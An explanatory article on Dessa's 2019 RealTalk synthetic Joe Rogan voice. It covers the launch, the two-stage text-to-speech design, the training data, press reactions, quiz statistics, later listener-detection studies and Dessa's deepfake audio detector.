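# RealTalk: Dessa's Synthetic Joe Rogan Voice of May 2019

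## What Dessa released in May 2019

RealTalk is a text-to-speech system that the Toronto company Dessa made public in May 2019 through a YouTube video. In the video, a synthetic voice imitates the American comedian and podcaster Joe Rogan. Rogan had hosted *The Joe Rogan Experience*, one of the world's most popular podcasts, since December 2009, so a very large audience knew his voice. He recorded none of the speech in the video, and according to Dessa, the software generated it from text that the company's engineers typed.

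Text-to-speech software turns written text into spoken audio. Voice assistants, navigation systems and reading aids for people with poor sight all use it. For a long time, the results sounded plainly artificial. *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) dates speech close to a human recording to "recent years" and credits deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Deep learning also made it possible to imitate a particular person. Given enough recordings of someone, a network can learn to read out sentences in that person's voice that the person never spoke. This kind of synthetic voice is called a voice clone.

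"Deepfake" is a broader term for audio, images or video made with machine learning to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Dessa's synthetic Rogan voice fits this definition. The word first referred to video, and Vice's *This AI-Generated Joe Rogan Voice Sounds So Real It's Scary* still used it only for face-swap videos, while other outlets covering the same story wrote of "audio deepfakes". Researchers still haven't agreed on a definition. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) collects hundreds of definitions from research papers. Among those from 2023, one covers only fake videos and another covers only audio that mimics real voices.

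### Synthetic voices in spring 2019

Six weeks before Dessa's video, the reporter Kaveh Waddell (2019), in *Axios Future*, described two ways to forge a voice. Modulation changes the quality of speech that a person has already spoken so that it seems to come from someone else. Synthesis, the method RealTalk uses, reads a typed phrase in the target's voice. The Montreal company Lyrebird already offered synthesis, and Adobe had an unreleased program, VoCo, that could also add, drop or rearrange words inside a genuine recording.

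Audio fakes lagged behind video fakes at the time. Anyone could download free face-swapping software, but good synthetic speech mostly came from startups, large technology companies and universities. Siwei Lyu, who directed a machine learning laboratory at SUNY Albany, told Waddell that a voice that could mimic an individual and say anything would "probably be a reality" in a couple of years.

A synthetic clip of the television host Ellen DeGeneres, which Axios described in *An AI-generated Ellen DeGeneres voice is the future of deepfakes* (2019), shows the state of the art in April. Pindrop, an Atlanta company that sells voice authentication to banks and insurers, made the clip to train its own defenses. Its system took in many hours of DeGeneres's speech, mostly narration from her audiobooks, and refined the imitation until the system could no longer distinguish it from her real voice.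 The reporter still could, because the clip captured DeGeneres's idiosyncrasies but had a robotic pace and cadence. Pindrop's chief executive, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, accepted the criticism, saying that synthesis systems reproduced the voice itself well but not yet "cadence, emotion and flair", which were still research problems.

The other well-known fake of the period was a joke by a hobbyist who went by Miles. It used six hours of the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson's speech to make him appear to rap Eminem's "Lose Yourself". Miles told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that their background was more in business analytics than in programming and that they had studied machine learning for several months. They worked from two recent research papers on style and prosody (the rhythm, stress and intonation of speech). Miles said the procedure was to train a model for hours on thousands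 of short audio clips of one speaker, with transcripts, so that it learned to speak in that person's style. Faking a voice was therefore already easier than Waddell's account suggests, at least for anyone who would accept rough results. *Aping Joe Rogan*, an item in The Batch, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the spoken fakes before RealTalk "impressive but generally low-fidelity".

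Even low-fidelity voice clones could be useful. The journalist Charlie Warzel had fooled his own mother with a synthetic copy of his voice, and a telephone line hides much of a clone's stiltedness. Voice cloning also had kinder uses. Two weeks before Dessa's launch, Axios' *Deepfakes for good* (2019) reported that Lyrebird was cloning the voices of people with ALS, a disease that can take away speech, so that they could keep communicating in something like their own voice.

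When the Rogan clips appeared, Axios returned to the DeGeneres recording for comparison. It noted that people could already type a phrase and hear a celebrity say it, but that the quality was new. According to Axios, the DeGeneres voice kept her trademark lilt but still sounded very robotic, while the Rogan voice was "nearly true to life". This is a journalist's impression rather than a measurement, and the two clips imitate different people. Still, it compares Dessa's work with its closest public rival from the previous month, and the difference Axios heard was in pace and cadence, where Balasubramaniyan had said the field was weak.

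### The company and the three engineers

Dessa, an unlikely source for a celebrity impression, got its start building machine learning applications for very large companies, according to the Canadian technology site BetaKit. Stephen Piron, Eric Kin-Ho Lee, Vince Wong and Ragavan Thurairatnam founded it in 2016 under the name DeepLearni.ng. Its first clients were banks, and in 2017 it began working with Scotiabank on credit card payment systems. After a year, according to a profile by Ivey Business School, it had a deep learning system running in the bank's operations and saving the bank money. The company raised $9 million from investors in September 2017.

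The company renamed itself Dessa in June 2018, explaining in a press release that AI now reached beyond deep learning and that its name should too (Dessa, 2018). It also announced as an adviser Alex Krizhevsky, who as a doctoral student in Toronto had created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom. Dessa planned to double its staff from about 40 to 80 by the end of that year. In February 2019, three months before RealTalk, Dessa (2019) still described itself as a builder of customized AI systems for enterprises and did not mention synthetic speech.

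Hashiam Kadhim, Joe Palermo (Joseph in some reports) and Rayhane Mama, three machine learning engineers at Dessa, made the Rogan voice. *Aping Joe Rogan* calls it their "independent project". Dessa's *We Just Created The Deepest Deepfake Yet. Here's Why* (2019), a later article about a video it made with the same voice, has a different emphasis. It describes RealTalk as a system "we developed" and says that one of the main objectives of releasing it was to make the public notice how realistic deepfakes were becoming.

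These accounts can both be true. Engineers often start projects on their own that their employer later adopts, and Dessa had adopted this one by the time of the launch. In the announcement, Krizhevsky, by then its principal machine learning architect, called the voice "one of the coolest, but scariest, things" he had yet seen in artificial intelligence. Still, the wish to warn the public is good evidence of why Dessa published the voice, but weaker evidence of why three engineers began building it.

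### The launch

Futurism's *This AI That Sounds Just Like Joe Rogan Should Terrify Us All* dates the unveiling to a Wednesday, apparently 15 May 2019. Most of the coverage followed on Friday 17 May. Axios and the Salt Lake City newspaper Deseret News reported the story that day, and Rogan responded on Twitter. Findlay's *Joe Rogan Responds To A.I. Voice Copy*, on the music site HotNewHipHop, also places the first reports and Rogan's reply within a single day.

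Gizmodo's *This AI-Generated Joe Rogan Voice Sounds Eerily Like the Real Thing* reports that Dessa released the video "last week", which is hard to reconcile with a 15 May release because Deseret News was already citing Gizmodo on 17 May. Either the video was on YouTube for some days before the announcement or Gizmodo used "last week" loosely. The second seems likelier because the other dates are so close together, and 15 May remains the best date.

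Dessa released the video, an announcement post on the blogging platform Medium, and a website, fakejoerogan.com, where visitors could try to tell the real Rogan from the synthetic one. It did not release the model, the code or the training data, but promised a technical overview within days.

### The clips

The video strings together several short comic monologues. According to the entertainment site Cheat Sheet, the first opens with the words "Friends, I've got something new to tell all of you". The synthetic Rogan then announces that he will sponsor a hockey team of chimpanzees. He says he is tired of hearing that chimps can't beat humans at sports, that they are superior athletes, and that these ones have been working out hard. Maxim's *Joe Rogan Responds To His Eerily Accurate AI-Generated Robot Impersonator* transcribes more of it, including a strict diet of bone broth and elk meat,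 though Findlay heard "elk milk". Nearly every report led with this clip, probably because the claim is too absurd for most listeners to take as news but close enough to what Rogan might ordinarily talk about that the voice and the material make each other more believable.

The voice then recites tongue twisters, which, unlike the hockey speech, nobody would mistake for an excerpt from the podcast. Tongue twisters pack similar sounds close together in an order that ordinary conversation rarely produces. A system that merely stitched together old recordings would presumably struggle with one, so a clean recital gives some support to Dessa's claim that it could type any phrase and have the voice say it.

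Vice reports that in another clip the voice complains of being trapped inside a robot, while ZME Science, a science news site, describes the voice discussing the advantages of being a robot. The two may be summarizing different parts of the same monologue. Deseret News also mentions a snippet about becoming a world-class doctor, which the other reports omit.

The last theme is the idea that life is a computer simulation. The synthetic Rogan says that now that deepfakes and fake voices exist, he is starting to believe that "we're not far off from simulations after all". Both the title and the script disclose the subject of the demonstration, so it is hard to call the video as a whole an attempt to deceive anyone. An excerpt could still mislead listeners, since it can circulate without the title.

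### The description under the video

Beneath the video, Dessa made stronger claims, which Mitch Findlay quotes at length in *Joe Rogan's Voice Replicated By A.I. With Hilarious & Disturbing Accuracy*. Dessa said that the audio was "100% generated from the artificial intelligence model", that the model had learned to produce breaths and mouth sounds "where it sees fit" to make the speech more natural, and that the result was the most human-like voice synthesis to date.

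The first claim rules out two suspicions, that a human impressionist had supplied the performance and that Dessa had cut up old episodes. A spokesperson repeated it in an email to Vice, saying that the engineers had trained the system on recordings of Rogan and that the audio came from "a text only input". In Waddell's terms, this was synthesis, not modulation. Nobody outside the company could check the claim at the time, because they would have needed to type a sentence into the system. They also couldn't tell how many attempts Dessa had discarded before choosing these clips, so the clips show how good the voice could be but are much weaker evidence of its usual quality.

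Scripts don't normally mark where to breathe. If the model placed the breaths without instruction, as Dessa says, it had picked up habits of Rogan's speech that are absent from the written words. Such habits are part of what the April voices lacked. Dessa offered no comparison with other systems to support the claim "most human-like". Axios's remarks on the DeGeneres clip are consistent with that claim, but they cover only one competitor.

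The description also stated that Dessa did not endorse Rogan's opinions. Findlay found this curious, and it is, since Dessa invented the opinions in the video. Dessa was most likely being cautious, because it had banks as clients and was imitating the voice of a man known for saying controversial things. Findlay also noticed that nothing showed whether Rogan had agreed to any of this.

### How far it traveled

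In an article on the follow-up video, Dessa wrote that more than 2 million people had viewed the original video on YouTube and that journalists from over 20 countries had covered it. One republished copy of the article is dated 11 August 2019, but the text refers to work released "earlier this fall" and looks back over six months, so the figures probably date from about November. YouTube counts plays rather than individual people, and because the title identified the video as an AI recreation, a play does not show that the viewer was fooled. The figures do show that the demonstration drew a great deal of attention, which Dessa said it wanted.

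The Batch's *All Synthetic, All the Time*, about a later AI-generated podcast that paired Rogan with Steve Jobs, called Dessa's clips "the first of a parade of fake celebrity voices", although Peterson's rap and Pindrop's DeGeneres voice already existed. More fake celebrity voices did follow, including further imitations of Rogan. Before Australia's election of 3 May 2025, a video circulated on Facebook in which his cloned voice disparaged the foreign minister, Penny Wong. AAP FactCheck's *AI-generated Joe Rogan voice attacking Foreign Minister Penny Wong shared online* found that the original video was labelled as AI-generated, but the Facebook version no longer had the label.

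People who heard the clips in 2019 had mixed reactions. One YouTube commenter joked that fans could now generate their own episodes of the podcast. Another called it "actually horrifying", because it would be so easy to set someone up. Listeners and the journalists who wrote about the video disagreed about how good the voice was once a listener knew to be suspicious, and about whether Dessa was right to show it to the public at all.

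## How the voice was made, and why Rogan's podcast suited it

In May 2019, Dessa said very little about how RealTalk worked beyond its text-only input and its training on Rogan's recordings. Its announcement said the model could copy anyone's voice "provided that sufficient data is available", but Vice, which quoted the line, gave no figure for how much was sufficient. *Aping Joe Rogan* said of the remaining details, "No one outside the company knows", though Dessa had promised to explain them in a technical overview.

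Dessa gave a fuller description in its later article on the Rogan video. Maxim's *This Creepy, Ultra-Realistic Joe Rogan Deepfake Is the First of Its Kind* attributes the article to Ragavan Thurairatnam, Dessa's co-founder and chief of machine learning. The article probably dates from late November 2019, because it discusses a New York Times documentary about the project that TheTVDB's *Fake Believe* (2019) lists as first airing on 24 November. Its short passage on the voice probably summarizes what Dessa had already disclosed, since the article links to a longer technical post from that summer.

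### From text to sound in two stages

Dessa describes RealTalk as two neural networks run in sequence. The first, an "attention-based sequence-to-sequence" network, turns text into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy each frequency of a sound carries at each moment. The second, a vocoder, turns the spectrogram into an audible waveform. It was a modified version of WaveNet, a network from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that generates sound one tiny step at a time.

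Dessa's article gives no diagram or settings. The best-known published system with the same two parts is Google's Tacotron 2, which Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) describe in detail in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*. Suppose someone types the first line of the chimp hockey clip, "Friends, I've got something new to tell all of you", and the speech lasts three seconds. The input is about 50 characters. Tacotron 2 adds a column of 80 numbers to the spectrogram for every 12.5 milliseconds of speech, which makes 240 columns. The finished waveform has 24,000 values per second, or 72,000 in all. RealTalk's exact numbers may have differed, but any system of this kind has to turn a few dozen characters into tens of thousands of sound values.

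Tacotron 2 first converts each character into a list of 512 numbers, then adjusts each list to reflect the characters around it. The adjustment is necessary because the same letter can stand for different sounds in English. The letter "o" sounds different in "got", "something" and "to", and only the neighboring letters show which sound is right.

The network then has to work out which letters belong to which moment of sound. Nobody marks this in the training recordings, which come with a transcript but no timings. Attention is the mechanism that finds the match. For each new column of the spectrogram, it gives every character a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. If h₁ to hₙ are the encoded characters and w₁ to wₙ their weights, the network builds the column from the sum

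c = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

together with the column it has just produced. At the start of the example, nearly all the weight falls on the first letters of "Friends", and it moves to the right as the sentence goes on. If the weight slips backward, the voice repeats a word, and if it jumps ahead, the voice skips one. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues also gave the attention mechanism a running total of its earlier weights, which encourages it to keep moving forward. After each column, the network estimates whether the sentence is over.

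The text doesn't specify timing, so the length of each sound depends on how many columns the network generates for it. This first stage sets the pace and cadence, which Axios had found robotic in the DeGeneres clip. The vocoder can make a badly timed sentence sound crisp but can't correct its timing.

A loudspeaker can't play a spectrogram directly, because it needs a complete waveform, and a spectrogram records how strong each frequency is but discards the phase (how the individual waves line up). An older algorithm called Griffin-Lim calculates an estimate of the missing phase. WaveNet learns from recordings to predict each value of the waveform from the values before it and from the spectrogram. Shen and colleagues tried both methods on the same type of spectrogram and asked people to rate the results from 1 to 5. Griffin-Lim scored 3.94 and WaveNet 4.51, a large gap on this scale. Among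 other changes, they modified WaveNet to accept spectrograms instead of hand-designed linguistic features. Dessa's article doesn't specify what its engineers modified.

A spectrogram is easier to predict from text than a raw waveform is, according to lecture notes from UC San Diego, because letters and waveforms differ so much. Using two stages also lets engineers swap in a better vocoder without rebuilding the first stage.

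### How close RealTalk was to Tacotron 2

Shen and colleagues trained Tacotron 2 on 24.6 hours of speech from one professional speaker. Raters gave its sentences an average of 4.53 out of 5, against 4.58 for real recordings of the same speaker and 4.17 for a Google system that stitched recorded fragments together. In side-by-side comparisons, raters slightly preferred the real recordings, mainly because Tacotron 2 sometimes mispronounced words. In another set of 100 sentences, the researchers found 6 with mispronunciations and 23 with unnatural prosody, such as stress on the wrong word. So a near-human voice was already possible in late 2017, at least with professional recordings, and prosody was the main remaining problem.

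Dessa's article never mentions Tacotron 2, but its wording suggests that RealTalk descended from that earlier system. The Tacotron 2 paper describes a sequence-to-sequence network followed by "a modified WaveNet model acting as a vocoder", which is very close to Dessa's phrasing.

Rayhane Mama, one of the three engineers, also knew the design well, having worked on an open version of Tacotron 2 for well over a year before the Rogan clips appeared. He published the code under the account Rayhane-mamah, in a public repository that Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists as created in December 2017, the month the Tacotron 2 paper came out. *Spontaneous conversational speech synthesis from found data*, by Székely, Henter and colleagues, uses the code and credits it to "R. Mama". *Efficient-VDVAE*, a 2022 paper on image generation by Hazami, Mama and Dessa co-founder Thurairatnam,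 has its code under the same account.

This makes Tacotron 2 the most likely starting point, but it doesn't show that RealTalk copied it. Shen and colleagues name two other systems that took a similar approach, Deep Voice 3 and Char2Wav, and Dessa's one-sentence description is loose enough to fit many similar designs.

RealTalk also seems to have had a way to add intonation, which the Tacotron 2 paper does not describe. Dessa's article includes one of the system's spectrograms, with normal, deep, short and long breaths marked in red. According to the caption, Rogan's speech in the training data was much flatter than this sample, and the engineers used "the features discussed earlier" to add intonation. No such features are discussed earlier in the article, so Dessa probably took the caption from its summer post.

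The caption complicates Dessa's claim in May that the audio came from "a text only input". The two statements can both be true if, for example, the engineers could mark up the text or adjust a setting before the system read it. In that case the audio would still be entirely computer-generated, but a person would have influenced the delivery, making it weaker evidence of what the model could do with unmarked text and no human adjustment.

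### Eight hours of clean speech

According to Dessa, the final dataset for the voice was eight hours of clean audio with transcripts. It contained about 4,000 clips, each 7 to 14 seconds long, of Rogan saying a single sentence.

These figures don't fit together well. Eight hours of audio divided among 4,000 clips gives an average of 7.2 seconds, barely above the stated minimum of 7. At least four in five clips would then have to be shorter than 8 seconds, but real sentences vary much more in length than that. If the lengths were spread evenly between 7 and 14 seconds, 4,000 clips would total almost 12 hours. Dessa most likely rounded its numbers loosely or gave a range that left out many shorter clips. The eight-hour total is probably the most reliable of the three figures, but it is still approximate.

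Dessa's eight-hour dataset was about a third the size of the one Shen and colleagues used. Gizmodo noted that Rogan had just released episode 1,299. Most episodes ran for two to three hours, so he had published roughly 2,600 to 3,900 hours of audio. Dessa's dataset would be 0.2 to 0.3% of that.

The engineers had good reason to leave so much out, because any sound that isn't in the transcript interferes with training. The system predicts sound from a transcript, compares it with the recording, and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. If a guest laughs over Rogan's sentence, the system has to treat the laugh as part of how Rogan pronounces those words. Music, echo and typing noises cause the same trouble, and a wrong word in the transcript teaches the system a wrong pronunciation. Numerals also matter, which is why Shen and colleagues wrote "16" as "sixteen". Short clips help because they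 give the attention mechanism fewer letters to match with the sound.

Székely and colleagues, at the KTH university in Stockholm, show how much of a podcast this kind of cleaning removes. In 2019 they used Mama's code to build a voice from 29 hours of a technology podcast with two speakers, choosing the one who talked more. A program that detects breaths cut the speech into 8,457 segments. The researchers listened to every segment and threw out those with noise, laughter or overlapping speech, which left 6,218 segments, a little over nine hours. At that rate, Dessa would have needed about 25 hours of raw audio, or roughly ten Rogan episodes. Guests do much of the talking on his show, so the real number could easily have been several times higher, but it would still have been a small part of the archive.

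Other developers filtered their recordings in a similar way. *DALL E for TTS* (2022), a developer's account of the TorToiSe speech system, describes cutting audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube audio into clips, keeping those of 2 to 12 seconds, and discarding any with background music, echo, noise or several people talking at once.

In a listening test with 34 people, Székely and colleagues compared their podcast voice with one trained on audiobooks. Listeners found the podcast voice better suited to casual conversation and public speeches, and the audiobook voice better for text meant to be read aloud. Pindrop had trained its DeGeneres voice mostly on audiobook narration, which may partly explain why it sounded stiffer than the Rogan voice. The evidence for this is limited, because the companies used different systems and Dessa called its own training data flat.

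It's unclear whether RealTalk learned only from the eight hours of Rogan's speech. Engineers can first train a system on a large collection of someone else's speech and then switch to the target speaker. In the KTH study, a voice trained only on the study's podcast recordings mispronounced 43 sounds in 400 test sentences, while one trained first on about 24 hours of another speaker's audiobooks mispronounced 13. Dessa's article doesn't mention any earlier training of this kind. If RealTalk had it, the system learned from more than eight hours of speech in total, though only eight hours were Rogan's.

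Other methods already needed far less audio of the person they imitated. Vice reported that Lyrebird could imitate a voice from a few minutes of audio, though Vice thought the Rogan voice stood out for its quality. Dessa predicted that within a few years, a few seconds of audio would be enough to make a lifelike copy of anyone's voice.

### Why Rogan

Dessa doesn't seem to have explained why it chose Rogan. Its November article calls his voice "one of the most famous voices in podcasting", but only in passing, and the passages of the May announcement that reporters quoted give no reason either. The closest thing to a reason is Dessa's stated aim of making the public notice how realistic deepfakes had become. A voice that millions of people know serves that aim better than a stranger's because listeners can judge the likeness for themselves, but Dessa didn't state that connection.

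Gizmodo, following The Verge, cited the quantity of Rogan's recordings as a reason he suited the project, and Vice likewise pointed to his several long episodes a week. Rogan gave a similar explanation on Instagram, writing in a post quoted by Cheat Sheet that he had "long ago left enough content out there" for people to make him say anything. The description of the New York Times documentary emphasizes his fame instead, describing the team's choice as "one of the internet's most recognizable personalities".

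The amount of speech Rogan had published is probably a weaker explanation for the choice than it looks. If eight clean hours were enough, then many podcasters, radio hosts and audiobook narrators had published enough to be copied. A huge archive still makes the work easier, since engineers can keep only the best sentences and cover more kinds of text. Shen and colleagues found that their system had trouble with some names in news headlines, and concluded that the training data has to cover the kind of text the system will read. Rogan's familiar subject matter may also have been an attraction, but that is a guess based on the clips, and Dessa does not say so in any of its quoted statements.

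### What Dessa kept back

In its November article, Dessa declines to share the model, the code or the data. Axios' *Revenge of the deepfake detectives* (2019) reported that the code the company did release that September was for a detector, a program that tries to tell synthetic recordings from genuine ones. Dessa's article also leaves out which episodes the clips came from, who or what transcribed them, how long training took and what hardware it used. The longer summer post may have included some of these details.

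Two of the engineers later disclosed more about another system in *NWT* (Mama, Tyndel and colleagues, 2021), whose authors also include Kadhim and Thurairatnam. *NWT* describes a system that generates video of the television host John Oliver from recorded speech. It names the source of the footage, lists each cleaning step and gives the layers of the networks. The reported average clip length of 7.46 seconds matches the total of 33.4 hours divided by 16,127 clips.

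They also published low scores for the system. At least 30 people rated each sample, and the best version averaged 2.84 out of 5 for overall naturalness, while real footage scored 4.80. Neither Dessa's November article nor the press coverage gives a comparable score for the Rogan voice. Dessa also doesn't explain how it selected the clips in the video. Outsiders had to judge the voice from those clips and from the quiz on fakejoerogan.com.

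## How convincing the voice was

Several publications agreed with Dessa's claim that RealTalk was the most human-like voice synthesis to date. The Verge's *This AI-generated Joe Rogan fake has to be heard to be believed* called it "by far the most convincing voice clone we've ever heard", after several earlier clones that had sounded stilted and robotic. Axios (2019) praised it nearly as highly. Futurism's *Faux Rogan* predicted that even people who knew Rogan's voice well would struggle to tell the fake audio from the real, and Maxim called the imitation "perfect", including the inflections.

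Other writers could hear a difference. *Aping Joe Rogan* calls the impersonation "remarkably true to life" but adds that its rhythm and intonation reveal that it is fake. Gizmodo wrote that the voice sounded a little stilted, like Rogan reading an advertisement rather than Rogan on a roll with a guest, but the same article calls it "nearly indistinguishable from the real thing".

The two camps disagreed less than these verdicts suggest, since none of these writers denied that the voice had Rogan's timbre, the tone quality by which listeners recognize a speaker. The complaints were all about delivery, which was also the weak point of the DeGeneres clip. The remaining flaws therefore probably came from RealTalk's first network, which controls timing, rather than its vocoder.

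### The quiz at fakejoerogan.com

Dessa's website had a quiz of eight clips, some real and some synthetic, according to HotHardware's *Dessa Clones Joe Rogan's Voice With AI*. Visitors labeled each clip "Joe Rogan" or "Faux Rogan" and immediately saw "Correct!" or "Nope!".

Three journalists reported how well they told the real voice from the fake. Vice's writer got seven right and heard only "slight inflections" separating the two. Paul Lilly of HotHardware got six after replaying several clips, and thought he would have got eight if he had trusted his instincts. Gizmodo's writer, who had heard a lot of Rogan over the years, reported "a failing grade" but didn't give the score.

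If someone hears no difference and guesses, the eight answers have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely outcomes. Of these, 28 contain exactly six right answers, 8 contain seven and 1 contains eight. A guesser therefore has a 37/256 (14.5%) chance of getting at least six right and a 9/256 (3.5%) chance of getting at least seven.

Lilly's score of six is weak evidence that he could hear the difference. Vice's seven is better evidence, because one person guessing has only a 3.5% chance of getting seven or more. But several journalists took the quiz, which weakens that evidence. If three people guess, the chance that at least one of them gets seven or more is about 10%.

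Gizmodo's failing grade is just as hard to interpret, because the writers at Vice and Gizmodo might have been equally good at identifying clips. A listener who correctly identifies three clips in four over the long run would get seven or more right on an eight-clip quiz 37% of the time and four or fewer 11% of the time.

The press coverage doesn't include total results from the thousands of visitors, which would have been far more informative. Those results would still have applied only to these eight clips, which Dessa chose. Dessa could pick its best synthetic sentences and set them beside real ones in which Rogan happened to sound as though he was reading. Short clips also make the fake harder to detect, as Gizmodo noticed, probably because they leave little rhythm to judge.

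In other ways, the quiz made the fakes easier to spot, because visitors knew that some clips were fake, listened for flaws and had real examples to compare. Lilly thought the flaws were mostly noticeable in that setting, and that a single fake clip on social media could easily trick someone. The instant feedback might also have taught visitors what to listen for, though *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a study from March 2026, found that brief training did not make people better at telling human speech from AI speech. It's unclear whether the fakes were, on balance, harder or easier to spot in the quiz than in real life.

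### Larger tests of newer clones

Researchers have since run much larger listening tests, though on newer systems than RealTalk. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They played 300 listeners 40 clips each, half of them real, without revealing the proportion. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

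At that overall rate of about 64%, a visitor to Dessa's quiz would average five right answers out of eight. Barrington and colleagues also list earlier studies of less advanced synthesis, which found accuracy of 70 to 80%, or about six out of eight. The scores from Vice and HotHardware are closer to the older figure. That is consistent with RealTalk being easier to catch than the clones of 2024, but scores from a handful of journalists are too few to confirm it.

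*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reported an even smaller difference between clones and real people. Fifty listeners in the UK judged 40 real voices and 40 ElevenLabs clones, each built from about four minutes of speech. They called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 70% and 72%. However, listeners had few cues to go on, because each recording was a single sentence read aloud and the researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real and cloned speech.

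In the same study, listeners called 40 real recordings human 81% of the time when they appeared beside generic AI voices, which sounded more artificial, and 62% of the time when the same recordings appeared beside the clones. A good fake makes people doubt genuine speech, so Gizmodo's writer may have failed Dessa's quiz partly by judging real recordings of Rogan to be fake.

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played these recordings to 172 people. Each person heard 20 real voices and 20 clones, once each, and average accuracy was 53.95%, barely above guessing. Listeners who said they had paid attention to breathing did slightly better, but this may be a fluke, because Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths. Ivory and colleagues also point out that people in an experiment know to be suspicious, so detection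 in ordinary life could be even worse. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) likewise concludes that hearing alone is not enough for reliable detection.

These listeners were judging strangers, whereas Rogan's fans know his voice well. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, came closer to his case by cloning the voices of 100 American public figures. They asked 1,290 listeners whether two recordings came from the same person, not whether either was fake. When listeners compared a celebrity's clone with a genuine recording of that celebrity, they answered that two different people were speaking 41% of the time. They gave the same answer 31% of the time for two genuine recordings of one celebrity, so cloning added only about ten percentage points to the confusion that ordinary variation in a voice already causes. Although the speakers were public figures, listeners failed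 to identify them in 78% of trials, so the study provides little evidence about fans.

Preliminary results from Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, suggest that familiarity with a speaker might even make a fake harder to spot. McVean reports for CREST, a British center for security research, that 120 listeners spotted 63% of AI clips of Donald Trump but around 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, a technology YouTuber with a smaller following. The Trump clone may simply have been better. But one listener decided that a speaker must be the real Trump because he was an "idiot", judging the person rather than the sound. Regular listeners could easily have made a similar mistake with the Rogan clips. As The Verge noted, Dessa's engineers obviously knew his favorite talking points, and a regular listener would expect to hear him discuss chimps and simulations.

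### Reading aloud and talking

Gizmodo's comparison with an advertisement may explain part of the voice's success. RealTalk turned written text into speech, so it only had to sound like Rogan reading. *AI Spontaneities?* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, argues that AI imitates fluent reading increasingly well but still can't talk the way people do in unplanned conversation. They say "um", repeat the start of a word, abandon sentences, laugh, and pause where no reader would. Transcripts usually omit these features, and even a skilled actor reading from one won't restore most of them.

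One of the post's examples comes from Rogan's 2024 interview with the investor Marc Andreessen, in which he asks whether an early program was "the very first web browser or the first u- like used by" many people. Dessa's clips had breaths and mouth sounds, but a few typed monologues don't show whether the system could have produced a sentence like that. It was trained on clean clips of single sentences, which makes this doubtful.

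Barrington and colleagues' results fit the same argument, since their listeners were more accurate on unscripted clips than on scripted ones. Six recordings were classified correctly by everyone who heard them. All six were real, and five were unscripted, with audible mouth clicks and "ums". In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 76.7% on unscripted clips and 56.7% on scripted ones. That difference was not statistically significant, and some of it may be because unscripted clips tended to be longer.

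A forger can make a synthetic voice sound more human by typing hesitations into the script. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote "uh", "um", pauses and repetitions into four scam-call scripts, then recorded them with two commercial AI voices and two human speakers. Their 22 listeners classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. This suggests that hesitations are weak evidence that a speaker is human, but with so few voices, the result may depend heavily on those particular speakers, and the AI voices did not imitate anyone.

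Newer systems need less help. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Maya1, that can produce laughter, sighs and hesitation on request. According to the Language Log post, AI could undoubtedly learn to talk spontaneously. But a long unscripted conversation would have been a much harder test for a 2019 system than anything Dessa published.

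### Dessa's detector

In September 2019, Dessa released its detector for synthetic speech. Ragavan Thurairatnam told Axios the company felt responsible for providing an antidote after making the Rogan voice. The code was free and open, but it ran on a Dessa platform that users had to download, so the company also stood to gain. Thurairatnam accepted that a forger could use the detector to train fakes that fool it, but thought it would help defenders more. Siwei Lyu of SUNY Albany disagreed, saying such code would probably help "more for making better generators".

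Dessa's *DeepFake Audio Detection Tutorial* describes the detector, a neural network that Dessa trained on spectrograms of short clips from ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of genuine and synthetic speech made for a research competition. The detector scored 85% accuracy and an F1 of 0.58 on the collection's test clips. Dessa presented it as a simple baseline for others to improve.

Accuracy is the share of all clips that a detector gets right. It can mislead when one kind of clip is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 clips are fake, a program that always answers "fake" scores 90% without analyzing anything. F1 guards against this by looking at one class of clip, for example the genuine ones. It combines precision (the share of clips the detector calls genuine that really are) with recall (the share of genuine clips it finds):

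F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This equals 2T / (2T + E), where T is the number of clips the detector correctly places in the class and E is its total number of errors.

Dessa doesn't specify which class its F1 refers to, but if it refers to only one, the F1 and accuracy together show how unbalanced the test set was. Among 1,000 clips, 85% accuracy means 150 errors, and an F1 of 0.58 then means that the detector correctly identified about 104 clips of that class. The class therefore contained between about 104 clips, if all the errors were false alarms, and 254, if they were all clips the detector missed. That is roughly a tenth to a quarter of the test set, so a program that always gave the other answer would have been between about 75% and 90% accurate.

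If genuine clips were rarer than fake ones, a program that always answers "fake" may have been more accurate than Dessa's detector. The detector was still more useful, because such a program never identifies a genuine clip and has an F1 of zero.

According to the tutorial, Dessa also tested the detector on RealTalk audio, but the tutorial doesn't include the score. That score would have been the most direct machine test of the RealTalk voice. It wouldn't have shown how the voice sounded to people, because machines and listeners can judge the same clone differently. Tang and Groh compared their listeners with eleven models. For most models, ratings of how similar two voices were partly matched human judgment. But when a model rated a clone as very close to its target, people were less likely to hear the same speaker than the model's scores for real recordings would predict. An earlier example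 of this mismatch is Pindrop's DeGeneres clip, which fooled Pindrop's own system but not the Axios reporter.

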